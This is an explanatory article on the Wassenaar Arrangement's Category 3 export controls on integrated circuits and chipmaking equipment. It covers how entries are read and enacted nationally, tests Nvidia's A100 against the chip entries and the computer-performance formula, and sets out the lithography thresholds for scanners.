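# Wassenaar Arrangement Category 3: export controls on integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment

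## How Category 3 is organised and how an entry becomes law

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary export-control regime in which 42 states agree on lists of items that will need an export licence. The Munitions List covers goods designed for military use, and the Dual-Use List covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Category 3 of the Dual-Use List, "Electronics", includes certain integrated circuits, the machines and materials needed to make them, and related software and know-how. Each numbered item is called an entry, and its parameters, such as speed, frequency or feature size, determine what it covers.

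An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular destination. To find out whether it needs a licence, a company selling a chip or a chipmaking machine abroad has to check whether its product fits the description in an entry, and then whether the country it exports from has put that entry, or a stricter one of its own, into law.

### Members and consensus

The Arrangement followed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Unlike CoCom members, Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's sales. According to Molnár's *General Debate Statement* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arrangement's secretariat, 33 states founded the Arrangement in 1996 and membership has since grown to 42.

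The members listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, where much of the chip and chipmaking-equipment industry is based. Russia is also a member. China and Taiwan are not, although Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced processors. Non-members can copy the lists into their own law, and Molnár counts 45 partner countries with which the Arrangement regularly discusses its technical work.

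The governing body is the plenary, a meeting of all members normally held each December in Vienna. It decides by consensus (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*), so any one of the 42 members can block a new entry or the removal of an old one. The European Commission (2025) attributed the small number of changes agreed in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. An Experts Group prepares the technical changes before the plenary. Members undertake to run rigorous national export controls, but the Arrangement has no inspectors, court or penalties and relies on each government to police its own exporters.

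### How to read an entry

The Dual-Use List has nine numbered categories, from special materials in Category 1 to aerospace and propulsion in Category 9, with Category 5 split between telecommunications and information security. The EU and UK lists add a Category 0 for nuclear items, making ten. Category 3 fills 28 pages of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (December 2022). Computers are in Category 4, so a processor and the server built around it are subject to different control criteria.

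Every category has the same five groups, each with a letter:

- **A**: systems, equipment and components. In Category 3 this means chips and other electronic parts.
- **B**: test, inspection and production equipment, such as the machines that print circuit patterns.
- **C**: materials, such as the wafers on which chipmakers build circuits.
- **D**: software.
- **E**: technology, which in export-control language means know-how: designs, process recipes, technical assistance.

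An entry's number shows where it sits in the list. In 3.A.1.a.7, the 3 stands for electronics, A for components, 1 for the first item in that group, a for integrated circuits, and 7 for field-programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. National lists drop the dots between the first three characters and pad the item number to three digits, so the same entry is 3A001.a.7 in the EU, the UK and the United States. In the EU list, the three digits also indicate an entry's origin. A number such as 3A001 marks an entry from the Wassenaar list, while 3A501 belongs to the "500 series", for items on which the members did not reach consensus. US numbers are a less reliable guide to origin, since 3A090, the US entry for AI chips, looks like a Wassenaar number but has no Wassenaar counterpart.

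An entry's wording determines how many of the listed properties a product must have to be covered. For example, entry 1.A.3 in Category 1 of the 2022 edition covers film, sheet, tape or ribbon made of non-"fusible" aromatic polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic, "having any of the following": a thickness above 0.254 mm, or a coating or lamination of carbon, graphite, metal or magnetic substances. Because the wording is "any", one of the two properties is enough. Where an entry has "all of the following" instead, it does not cover a product that narrowly misses even one parameter.

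A Note below the parameters exempts polyimide film that is coated or laminated with copper and designed for printed circuit boards. This is the most common electronic use of the film, so a reader who stopped at the parameters would apply for a licence unnecessarily. Notes are as binding as the text above them. Some narrow an entry, as this one does, and others specify things it includes. An "N.B." only refers the reader elsewhere, in this case to the separate entry for "fusible" polyimides.

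A term in double quotation marks, like "fusible", has one definition for the whole list, given in a glossary at the back. A term in single quotation marks has a meaning specific to its entry, given in a Technical Note beside it. Technical Notes also give measurement methods and formulas, and much in Category 3 depends on them.

Some notes apply to a whole category or to the whole list. Under Note 1 to Category 3, a component specially designed for another piece of equipment generally takes the control status of that equipment, with some sub-entries excepted. *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers dual-use controls, added 3A001.b.12 to the exceptions, so the radio transmit modules it covers now keep their own classification whatever equipment they go into. Under the General Technology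 Note, technology "required" to develop, produce or use a controlled item stays controlled even when it is applied to an uncontrolled one, unless it is already in the public domain or is basic scientific research.

The same US rule corrected a power threshold in 3A001.b.4 from 48.54 to 48.45 decibel-milliwatts, because two digits had evidently been swapped. The error had raised the threshold from about 70 watts to 71.4.

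### What earns an item a place

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page includes the criteria members use to choose what goes on the lists. A dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members then consider whether buyers can get it from non-member countries, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. An item that another regime, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, already controls should not normally go on the Wassenaar list.

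Members seem to remove or loosen entries largely because the goods are available outside the membership. In 2021 they dropped fluorinated silicone fluids after market research showed that non-members had spent two decades developing or acquiring the expertise to make them. They also raised the power limit for one class of semiconductor laser from 15 to 25 watts because more powerful ones were on sale elsewhere.

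Growth in civilian use can have the same effect, as a narrow change to Category 3 in 2021 shows. Entry 3.A.1.b.11 covers frequency synthesiser assemblies, circuits that generate precise radio frequencies, if they can jump quickly across a wide enough band. The limit had been a jump of more than 2.2 GHz at frequencies up to 90 GHz, but car makers use 76 to 81 GHz for anti-collision radar, and their equipment needs more bandwidth than that. The members therefore kept the 2.2 GHz limit up to 75 GHz and raised it to 5 GHz between 75 and 90 GHz. The new limit equals the width of the car-radar band, so an assembly that can jump across the full band but no further stays outside the entry.

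Entries must have a clear specification, but a fixed number becomes outdated as technology improves. The list measures computer speed by Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only high-precision arithmetic and is expressed in weighted teraflops. In 2021 the members raised the computer threshold from 29 to 70 because ordinary database servers were about to exceed the old limit. They expected the new one to last only "a few years' growth".

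Some entries also appear on a Sensitive List, and a few of those on a shorter Very Sensitive List. Under the criteria, the Sensitive List is for key elements of advanced conventional military capabilities, and the Very Sensitive List is for items essential to the most advanced of those capabilities. These listings affect what governments report to each other more than what exporters must do. For ordinary dual-use items, members report refusals of licences for exports to non-members as twice-yearly totals. For Sensitive List items, they report each refusal individually within 60 days, and also report twice-yearly totals of approvals. A US government page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes Sensitive List items as "militarily critical" and records a US commitment to share as much information as possible about shipments to non-members. Some of these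 items can still be exported from the United States without an individual licence, under a licence exception. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) marks Sensitive and Very Sensitive entries WS and WVS in the margin, and ordinary Wassenaar entries W.

### From plenary to national law

A Category 3 entry does not bind a company until a state enacts it. According to the Control Lists page, dates of implementation and entry into effect may vary between members. The decisions of December 2021 took effect on different dates even within a single country.

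The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records that Covid had kept the members from holding a regular plenary meeting since 2019, so in 2021 they decided on two years of work at once. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021), dated 22 December 2021, lists the differences between the old edition, WA-LIST (19) 1, and the new one, WA-LIST (21) 1, where the number in brackets is the year. The members had agreed the new controls by that date, but American exporters did not yet have to comply with them.

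The United States then implemented the package in two rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security first issued an interim final rule on 15 August 2022, covering four technologies that met the criteria for "emerging or foundational technologies" in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Three of the four belong to Category 3: the wafer materials gallium oxide and diamond, and design software for a new type of transistor. The fourth was a combustion technology for engines. The rule of 24 February 2023 covered the rest of the package, after the December 2022 plenary had already agreed the next edition of the list.

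Even then, one change was delayed because American law requires a report to Congress 60 days before the government changes the computer-speed threshold. The Secretary of Commerce sent that report on 13 January 2023, and the threshold rose from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops on 14 March. Because the change relaxed the control, the delay protected no one, and American server makers still needed licences that a competitor in a faster-moving member state might no longer need.

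In the EU, the Commission updates the list through a delegated regulation, which the European Parliament and the Council have two months to oppose. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* traces one update from adoption on 8 September 2025 to publication on 14 November. Preparing an update takes longer than this final stage. For the decisions of December 2025, the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) lists working papers for meetings of national officials in January and April 2026. The Commission announced the update on 14 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), and *Check your material master*, a guide by the customs-software firm AEB, says it takes effect on 20 November. The British government laid its own regulations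 before Parliament on 3 November 2026, according to the official text reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

| Decisions of | Enacted by | Date | Time elapsed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | United States, four technologies | 15 August 2022 | about 8 months | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2021 | United States, most other changes | 24 February 2023 | 14 months | Bureau of Industry and Security |
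| December 2021 | United States, computer threshold | 14 March 2023 | nearly 15 months | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | European Union | 15 November 2025 | 11 months | University of Liège |
| December 2025 | European Union | 20 November 2026 | 11½ months | AEB |
| December 2025 | United Kingdom | 1 December 2026 (due) | 12 months | Mr. Sanctions |

A lag of about a year looks normal, and it can be longer. The latest Wassenaar list incorporated in one edition of Global Affairs Canada's guide to the country's export control list is from December 2023. Someone classifying a chip needs the national text in force on the day of export. The newest Wassenaar list is mainly useful for predicting how that text will change.

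When the United States removed the silicone fluids from its control list, they fell into a residual class called EAR99, which is still subject to American export law. Most EAR99 goods need no licence, but restrictions on particular buyers, destinations and end uses continue to apply.

Enactment determines which items need a licence, but the Arrangement's founding document, the Initial Elements of 1996, leaves each member to decide whether to grant one. This is also true in the EU, where the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) applies directly in every member state but each state's own authorities decide licence applications. Two governments with identically worded entries can therefore decide the same application differently. A member that approves a sale another has refused in the past three years only has to notify the other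 members.

### The 2025 and 2026 plenaries

The 29th plenary met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. Its chair's statement gives examples of the changes. Members updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they now consider to have no military significance. None of these examples is a chip or chipmaking machine, though smaller edits to Category 3 remain possible. The EU update that brings the 2025 decisions into law also suggests that the plenary added no chips or chipmaking equipment, because the additions AEB describes for them are all in 3A501 and 3B501, outside the agreed list.

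The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) reports that the new edition came out on 5 December 2025. The Arrangement has since replaced it with a corrected version, WA-LIST (25) 1 Corr., which was still current in late November 2026. The members were due to hold another plenary in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 5 December.

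## Testing a chip against the agreed entries

Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, is a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) used to train and run neural networks. It was one of the first AI accelerators for which the United States required export licences on its own initiative. Checking it against the agreed list starts with entry 3.A.1.a, "general purpose integrated circuits", which has 14 numbered sub-entries, two of them no longer in use.

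The limits below come from the December 2022 edition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so an exporter should check each figure against the current edition. The list does not explain what each limit is for, and most of the military uses given here are inferences from what such chips do.

### The A100 against 3.A.1.a

Entry a.1 covers chips designed or rated to withstand heavy radiation. One of its three limits is a total dose of 5,000 gray, about a thousand times what would kill a person. The others concern a short, intense pulse and a heavy flux of neutrons. Satellites need such chips, and so do missiles that have to keep working near a nuclear explosion. The 2001 US *Commerce Control List* applied both missile-technology and national-security controls to the total-dose limit. A commercial chip does not fall under a.1 just because it survives the dose; the maker must have designed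 or rated it to do so. Nvidia does not design or rate the A100 for such exposure.

The next entry, a.2, covers processors, converters and several other types of chip if their makers rate them for ambient temperatures above 125°C, below -55°C, or across the whole range between the two. Military electronics have traditionally had to work across that range, for instance in an aircraft that climbs from a desert runway to high altitude. A chip rated from -40°C to 125°C is outside the entry, and chips for civilian cars and trains are exempt. The A100 works in cooled server rooms and has a much narrower rating, so a.2 does not cover it.

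Entry a.3 covers processors that are made from a compound semiconductor and have a clock speed above 40 MHz. Compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide once offered faster logic than silicon, and they tolerate radiation well, which suited them to military signal processing. The A100 runs at up to 1,410 MHz, 35 times the limit, but a.3 does not cover it because it is a silicon chip. Entry a.11, which covers other digital chips based on compound semiconductors, does not apply for the same reason.

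Several entries deal with chips that connect digital circuits to radio, light or sensors. Entry a.5 covers analogue-to-digital converters, which turn a signal into numbers, and fast digital-to-analogue converters. For analogue-to-digital converters, the speed limit falls as resolution rises, from 1.3 billion samples a second for an 8-bit converter to 65 million for a 16-bit one. Radar and electronic-warfare receivers rely on these chips, and the 2001 US list had a further entry for ruggedised converters usable in missiles. Entry a.6 covers optical chips that combine a laser, a light detector and waveguides, a.13 covers chips that synthesise radio waveforms, and a.14 covers converters that also store or process the data. The A100 exchanges only digital data, over electrical connections, so none of these entries covers it.

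The A100 exceeds a limit in a.7, but the entry doesn't cover this kind of chip. It covers field-programmable logic devices with more than 700 inputs and outputs, or with a total one-way serial data rate of at least 500 gigabits per second. Such devices are useful in radar and jamming equipment because engineers can reconfigure the circuits when an opponent changes its signals. The A100's NVLink connections to other GPUs carry 2,400 gigabits per second in each direction, nearly five times the limit. But the A100 is not a field-programmable logic device, because its buyer programs it with software and cannot reconfigure its circuits.

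Entry a.10 covers custom chips when the manufacturer does not know what they do, or does not know the control status of the equipment they will go into. The chip must also have more than 1,500 terminals, a typical gate delay below 0.02 nanoseconds or an operating frequency above 3 GHz. Without this entry, a company could build a chip to a customer's secret design, perhaps for a missile's guidance system, and export it by claiming not to know what the chip was for. The entry does not cover the A100, which is a catalogue product with a published function.

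Entry a.12 covers Fast Fourier Transform (FFT) processors. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies, a basic step in radar, sonar and the interception of communications. The entry applies if a transform of N points takes less than (N log₂ N)/20,480 milliseconds, which is 500 microseconds for 1,024 points. By the usual count, a transform of that size needs about 51,000 arithmetic operations, so a chip reaches the limit at roughly 100 million operations a second. Any modern phone is far faster. The entry therefore makes sense only if "FFT processor" means a chip built for that task, which the A100 is not.

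Under Note 2 to group A, many chips designed for a specific function in another piece of equipment take that equipment's status. Nvidia did not design the A100 for one particular machine, so this note does not change its status. Note 3 applies the same limits to wafers once the function of their chips has been determined, so an uncut wafer of A100s has the same status as the finished chips.

### Neural network integrated circuits

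The remaining entry, a.9, consists of the words "Neural network integrated circuits". It has no threshold or note, and the phrase is not in the quotation marks used for defined terms. Taken literally, it could cover any chip built to run neural networks. That description fits Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which does little else, better than the A100, which scientists also use for simulations. Many ordinary phone processors now include a circuit for neural networks, so a literal reading could require licences for those too.

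The entry is much older than today's AI accelerators. The wording was the same in the 2001 US text, and exporters could not use the licence exception for civilian buyers for chips it covered. Some earlier neural network chips, such as one Intel introduced in 1989, had artificial neurons and adjustable connections built directly into the circuit.

A definition in Category 4 fits this older type of hardware. Entry 4.A.4.b covers 'neural computers', devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the weights and number of connections between components based on earlier data. An A100 stores a neural network's weights as numbers in memory, and software changes them without altering the wiring. The A100 is therefore not a neural computer under this definition, although some experimental "neuromorphic" chips, which learn through their own circuits, may be. The definition applies only to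 4.A.4.b, so it is only a guide to interpreting a.9.

The neighbouring entry, 4.A.4.a, covers 'systolic array computers', but the list limits that term to computers whose users can control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates. TPU users cannot do this, so the entry does not cover the TPU, even though engineers call its main arithmetic unit a systolic array. Members have written no such limit into a.9.

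Governments also seem to read the neural network entry narrowly. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the A100 to China and Russia, according to the company's disclosure to investors. If officials had considered the A100 a neural network integrated circuit, sales to China would already have needed a licence. That October the United States added its own controls on advanced computing chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) likewise lists GPUs, TPUs and "neural processors" in a separate entry, 3U090, in its *Directive Unlisted Category AI Chips* (2025).

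The wording of the *UK Export Control List* (2025) is a smaller clue. Its entry 3A501.a.15, for chips that work near absolute zero, excludes any chip already in 3A001.a.2. The next entry, 3A501.a.16, covers AI chips but has no such exclusion for 3A001.a.9, so the drafters probably did not expect those two entries to overlap. This evidence is indirect, because a government may also add a precise entry when it is unsure what a vague one covers.

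Official interpretations of a.9 are hard to find. Licensing authorities classify individual products when exporters ask, but they seldom publish the answers. The narrow reading seems better, and under it the A100 falls outside 3.A.1.a. The maker of a chip that only runs neural networks would still be wise to get a classification in writing.

### The old limit on processor speed

The A100 would have been controlled under the list two decades earlier. In the 2001 US text, 3A001.a.3 covered a processor that met any one of three tests. One, the only test that survives today, covered processors made from compound semiconductors and running above 40 MHz. Another covered processors with an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide and a speed of at least 6,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The third covered processors with more than one port for linking processors in parallel at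 over 2.5 megabytes per second.

The A100 exceeds the limits in both of the tests that were later removed. MTOPS and modern speed ratings are not quite the same measure, but in 64-bit arithmetic alone the A100 is more than a thousand times faster than the old limit. Each of its 12 NVLink connections carries 25 gigabytes per second in each direction, which is 10,000 times the old limit for a port.

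Neither test is in the December 2022 edition. The speed test appears to have gone in early 2003, when the United States replaced it with a narrower control on fast general-purpose processors for military buyers in certain countries. The likely reason is that ordinary desktop processors were reaching 6,500 MTOPS. Members could hardly control the export of something that any computer shop sold. For other types of chip they raised the limits or changed what the limits measure:

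| Entry | 2001 (*Commerce Control List*) | December 2022 (Wassenaar Arrangement) |
|---|---|---|
| a.3, processors | 6,500 MTOPS and 32 bits; or compound semiconductor above 40 MHz; or more than one port above 2.5 megabytes per second | Compound semiconductor above 40 MHz |
| a.7, field-programmable logic | More than 30,000 gates; or gate delay below 0.4 ns; or toggle frequency above 133 MHz | More than 700 inputs/outputs; or 500 gigabits per second or more |
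| a.9, neural network chips | All | All |
| a.10, custom chips of unknown function | More than 208 terminals; or gate delay below 0.35 ns; or above 3 GHz | More than 1,500 terminals; or gate delay below 0.02 ns; or above 3 GHz |
| a.12, FFT processors (1,024 points) | Less than 1 millisecond | Less than 0.5 milliseconds |

### From the chip to the computer

A chip that is outside Category 3 can still be part of a computer that Category 4 covers. Entry 4.A.3.b applies to digital computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops (WT). The formula adds up the contributions of all the processors in the machine:

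APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's theoretical maximum rate of 64-bit or larger floating-point additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for a 'vector processor' and 0.3 for any other kind.

The A100 has 108 processing blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each block's tensor cores, which are special circuits for matrix arithmetic, can perform 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle at 64-bit precision, so the whole chip can perform 13,824 operations per cycle. At 1.41 billion cycles per second, the A100's R is 19.5 trillion operations per second, or 19.5 teraflops.

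The weight is harder to settle. For the APP formula, a vector processor needs at least eight vector registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. (A vector register is a small store inside the processor that holds a row of numbers to be processed together.) The A100 runs its calculations in groups of 32, so if a register shared by such a group counts as a vector register, it holds only 32 numbers and falls short. That suggests a weight of 0.3, which gives an APP of about 5.9 WT. A weight of 0.9 would give 17.6 WT, still far below the threshold.

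Whether a server with eight A100s exceeds the threshold depends on which weight is used. The formula adds processors together when they operate simultaneously and share memory through hardware, as GPUs connected by NVLink can. Eight A100s come to 46.8 WT at the lower weight, which is under the threshold, and 140.4 WT at the higher weight, which is double the threshold. The server would have exceeded the 29 WT threshold that applied until the 2021 changes at either weight.

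The table repeats the calculation for the H100, Nvidia's next data-centre GPU, and for the B300, which Nvidia began shipping in 2025. Nvidia gave the B300 very little 64-bit capacity and used the space for low-precision arithmetic. The speeds are Nvidia's ratings, rounded. They leave out the servers' ordinary processors, which would add a few WT but not change any of the results.

| System | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 64-bit speed (teraflops) | APP at weight 0.3 | APP at weight 0.9 | Above 70 WT? |
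|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | 312 | 19.5 | 5.9 | 17.6 | No |
| Eight A100s | 2,500 | 156 | 46.8 | 140.4 | Only at 0.9 |
| One H100 | 990 | 67 | 20.1 | 60.3 | No |
| Eight H100s | 7,900 | 536 | 160.8 | 482.4 | Yes |
| One B300 | 2,250 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | No |
| Eight B300s | 18,000 | 10 | 3 | 9 | No |

The eight-chip H100 server exceeds the APP threshold at either weight. The B300 server is more than twice as fast as the H100 server in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, yet its APP is far below the threshold. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an R of zero, so adding any number of these chips to a computer would not raise its APP.

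Low-precision speed does not count because APP measures the performance that scientific simulation needs. Programs that model a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a missile repeat calculations many millions of times, and small rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits, which keeps the errors small. Neural networks tolerate much coarser numbers, and as chip designers moved to 16, 8 and even 4 bits, APP became a poor guide to a machine's capacity for AI.

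APP also omits most of a large data centre's computing power, because under Note 5 to the formula exporters do not add together processors connected by local or wide area networks. A thousand B300 servers on an ordinary data-centre network therefore count as a thousand separate computers, each with an APP of 3 WT at the lower weight. Entry 4.A.3.g covers equipment specially designed to combine computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second, but it exempts internal connections and "network access controllers".

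Exporters can need a licence for technology even when the hardware doesn't need one. Entry 4.E.1.b covers technology for developing or producing computers with an APP above 24 WT, and 4.D.1.b sets the same limit for software. With the lower weight, an eight-chip A100 server is above that limit but below the hardware threshold. Under the agreed list, a company could export the server without a licence but would need one to export the technology required to develop or produce it.

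### Know-how for processor cores

Entry 3.E.1 covers technology for developing or producing items in Category 3's other groups. Since 3.A.1 does not cover the A100, 3.E.1 does not cover its design either. Entry 3.E.2 fills part of that gap by covering technology for developing or producing certain processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry out instructions, whether or not the finished chip needs a licence.

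The core must have an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide, and one of three further features:

- a vector unit that performs more than two calculations at once on rows of 32-bit or larger floating-point numbers, with registers of at least 32 numbers each;
- more than four 64-bit or larger floating-point results per cycle;
- more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results per cycle, a type of arithmetic common in signal processing.

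If one of the A100's processing blocks counts as a core, it exceeds the 64-bit limit of four results per cycle by producing at least 64. It may also qualify as a vector unit, because 3.E.2 requires registers of only 32 numbers, while the APP formula requires 64. The same hardware could therefore be a vector processor in Category 3 but not in Category 4. A B300 core has much less 64-bit capacity, but the limit for vector units concerns 32-bit arithmetic, so cutting 64-bit speed does not remove a design from the scope of 3.E.2, although it does remove a server from the scope of 4.A.3.

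Older designs are exempt if they use manufacturing technology of 0.130 micrometres or coarser and have no more than five metal layers. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the A100 on a process it calls 7-nanometre, which is several generations more advanced. Another note exempts technology for "multimedia extensions", instructions that let ordinary processors handle sound and video quickly. The note does not define the term, and the vector instructions in today's PC processors grew out of such extensions, so it is unclear how much the exemption covers.

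3.E.2 matters most to companies that license core designs to other chipmakers or share them with engineers abroad. *A Growing Yard*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the US government review its controls on licences for processor cores and instruction sets, because exporting them could undermine restrictions on the chips themselves. 3.E.2 already covers the technology for some of those cores, though not for designs in the public domain.

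## Testing chipmaking machines, materials, software and know-how

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a wafer, usually of silicon. For each layer, machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive material called a resist, and project a pattern onto the resist through a mask. They then etch away the unprotected parts of the film, or fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. A processor like the A100 takes hundreds of these steps. Entry 3.B.1 covers some of the machines and masks, and components specially designed for them, while 3.B.2 covers some test equipment.

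The wording of 3.B.1 has barely changed since 2022. The UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025), dated 16 December, has the same machine limits as the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2022 list, with one exception. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records only new cross-references and a relocated definition in 3B001 from the December 2024 decisions. Exporters should still confirm the limits below in WA-LIST (25) 1 Corr.

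### Growing layers and implanting atoms

Epitaxy is the growth of a crystal layer that continues the crystal beneath it. Makers of radio and laser chips use it to stack thin layers of different semiconductors. Sub-entry a.1 covers machines that grow a layer of any material other than silicon, if its thickness varies by less than ±2.5% across at least 75 mm. Sub-entry a.2 covers reactors that grow compound semiconductors from metal-bearing gases by metal organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD). Sub-entry a.3 covers molecular beam epitaxy machines, which deposit atoms from beams in a vacuum.

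Only the MOCVD limit has changed. In the 2022 edition, it applied to reactors designed for materials with at least two of seven elements: aluminium, gallium, indium, arsenic, phosphorus, antimony and nitrogen. The UK text adds oxygen, which extends the limit to reactors designed for gallium oxide, a material that members added to the control list in 2021. The change probably dates from the 2023 plenary, since the EU's summary of the following year's changes does not mention it.

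Because a.1 excludes silicon, it leaves out much of the epitaxy equipment in ordinary processor factories. It is less clear whether a.1 covers machines that grow silicon germanium. Silicon germanium is literally a material other than silicon, but the EU and the UK have written a separate entry for certain machines that grow it, so their drafters may have doubted that a.1 was enough.

Ion implanters fire charged atoms into a wafer. Processor factories mostly implant boron, phosphorus and arsenic, and none of the limits in sub-entry b is specific to those elements. An ordinary implanter is therefore outside the entry unless it can write a pattern directly with its beam. The remaining limits concern powerful beams of other elements:

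- hydrogen, deuterium or helium, at 20 keV and 10 milliamperes or more;
- oxygen, at 65 keV and 45 milliamperes or more, into a heated wafer;
- silicon, at 20 keV and 10 milliamperes or more, into a wafer heated to at least 600°C.

Implanting either hydrogen or oxygen can produce silicon-on-insulator wafers, in which a buried layer of oxide separates the circuits from the rest of the wafer. Chips on these wafers resist radiation better, which probably explains the military interest. Members deleted another implanter limit in 2012.

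They also removed two whole classes of machine from the list: plasma deposition equipment, which lays down thin films, in 2011, and plasma etchers, which cut the pattern into a film, in 2015. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department concluded that Chinese factories could already buy comparable etchers from a domestic maker. A licence requirement in the member states could therefore do little except reduce their own companies' sales.

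Sub-entry e covers automated systems that move wafers between several process chambers without breaking the vacuum. The system must have connections for more than two functionally different tools, and only the epitaxy machines and implanters covered by sub-entries a and b count. A system that links etching chambers to ordinary deposition chambers is not covered, however many chambers it connects.

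### The lithography test

A lithography scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer, one small field at a time. Sub-entry f.1 covers a scanner if it meets either of two tests: its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or its 'Minimum Resolvable Feature size' (MRF) is 45 nm or less. The list calculates the MRF from the machine's optics:

MRF = (wavelength × K) ÷ numerical aperture, where K = 0.35

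The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and a wider cone lets the machine print finer detail. The EU uses the same thresholds and value of K, as a correction to the lithography entry in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) shows.

The most advanced machines that do not use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light are deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners. They use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their MRF is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nm. The entry covers machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or have an MRF of 45 nm or less, so it does not cover immersion scanners. It covers EUV scanners because they use 13.5 nm light.

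| Scanner | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | MRF (nm) | Covered by f.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older DUV | 248 | 0.93 | 93.3 | No |
| DUV without water | 193 | 0.93 | 72.6 | No |
| DUV immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50.0 | No |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14.3 | Yes |
| EUV, high aperture | 13.5 | 0.55 | 8.6 | Yes |

A better lens would not bring the MRF of a 193 nm immersion scanner down to 45 nm. That would take a numerical aperture of at least 1.50, but the aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid, and water's index at this wavelength is about 1.44. Even a perfect lens would give an MRF of 46.9 nm. Chipmakers once studied liquids with a higher refractive index but gave them up. The MRF test therefore adds almost nothing to the wavelength test, because every scanner now on sale that meets the MRF test also uses light shorter than 193 nm.

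### Why immersion scanners can print finer patterns

The formula is a version of the Rayleigh criterion from optics. SemiAnalysis' *The gaps in the new China lithography* explains that in the ordinary version the coefficient k1 varies with many factors. Engineers have lowered it over the years with better resists, masks and illumination. For evenly spaced lines in a single exposure, k1 cannot physically go below 0.25, which means 35.7 nm for an immersion scanner. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, rates its immersion scanners at 38 nm, which is finer than 45 nm, but the entry counts only the calculated 50 nm.

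The gap widens when a factory exposes the same layer more than once. Chipmakers describe the density of a pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next, which is about twice the width of a line. At a line width of 38 nm, a single exposure can print a pitch of 76 nm. SemiAnalysis puts the minimum metal pitch at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, at 64 nm for its 16 and 12 nm processes, 40 nm for 7 nm and 28 nm for 5 nm. (Process names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.) All three pitches are too fine for a single immersion exposure.

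One way round this is to print lines 80 nm apart, etch them into a hard film, coat the wafer with fresh resist and print a second set of lines, shifted by 40 nm to fall in the gaps. The finished pitch is 40 nm, although each exposure had a pitch of 80 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning gets the same pitch from one exposure of the dense lines. The factory prints temporary lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches until the film remains only on their sides. It then removes the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls of film from each. A second round halves the pitch again. Deposition and etching machines do most of the extra work, and members removed these classes from the list in 2011 and 2015.

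TSMC makes the A100 on its first 7 nm process, which used immersion scanners and no EUV. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer without EUV machines. The agreed list therefore leaves out both the A100, an important AI accelerator, and the immersion scanners used to make it.

Multiple exposure adds steps, each of which can introduce a defect, and successive patterns have to line up. If the gaps between lines should be 20 nm wide, an error of 3 nm makes one gap 17 nm and its neighbour 23 nm. TSMC turned to EUV for its 5 nm process, although four-fold patterning can in principle reach a 28 nm pitch. Alignment accuracy, called overlay, is thus a better guide than the MRF to what an immersion scanner can do in a factory. The Dutch, Japanese and US controls on immersion scanners use overlay as a criterion, as does EU entry 3B501. A Latvian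 government document includes an overlay limit of 1.50 nm in the text of 3.B.1.f itself, which may reflect a proposal to amend the agreed entry.

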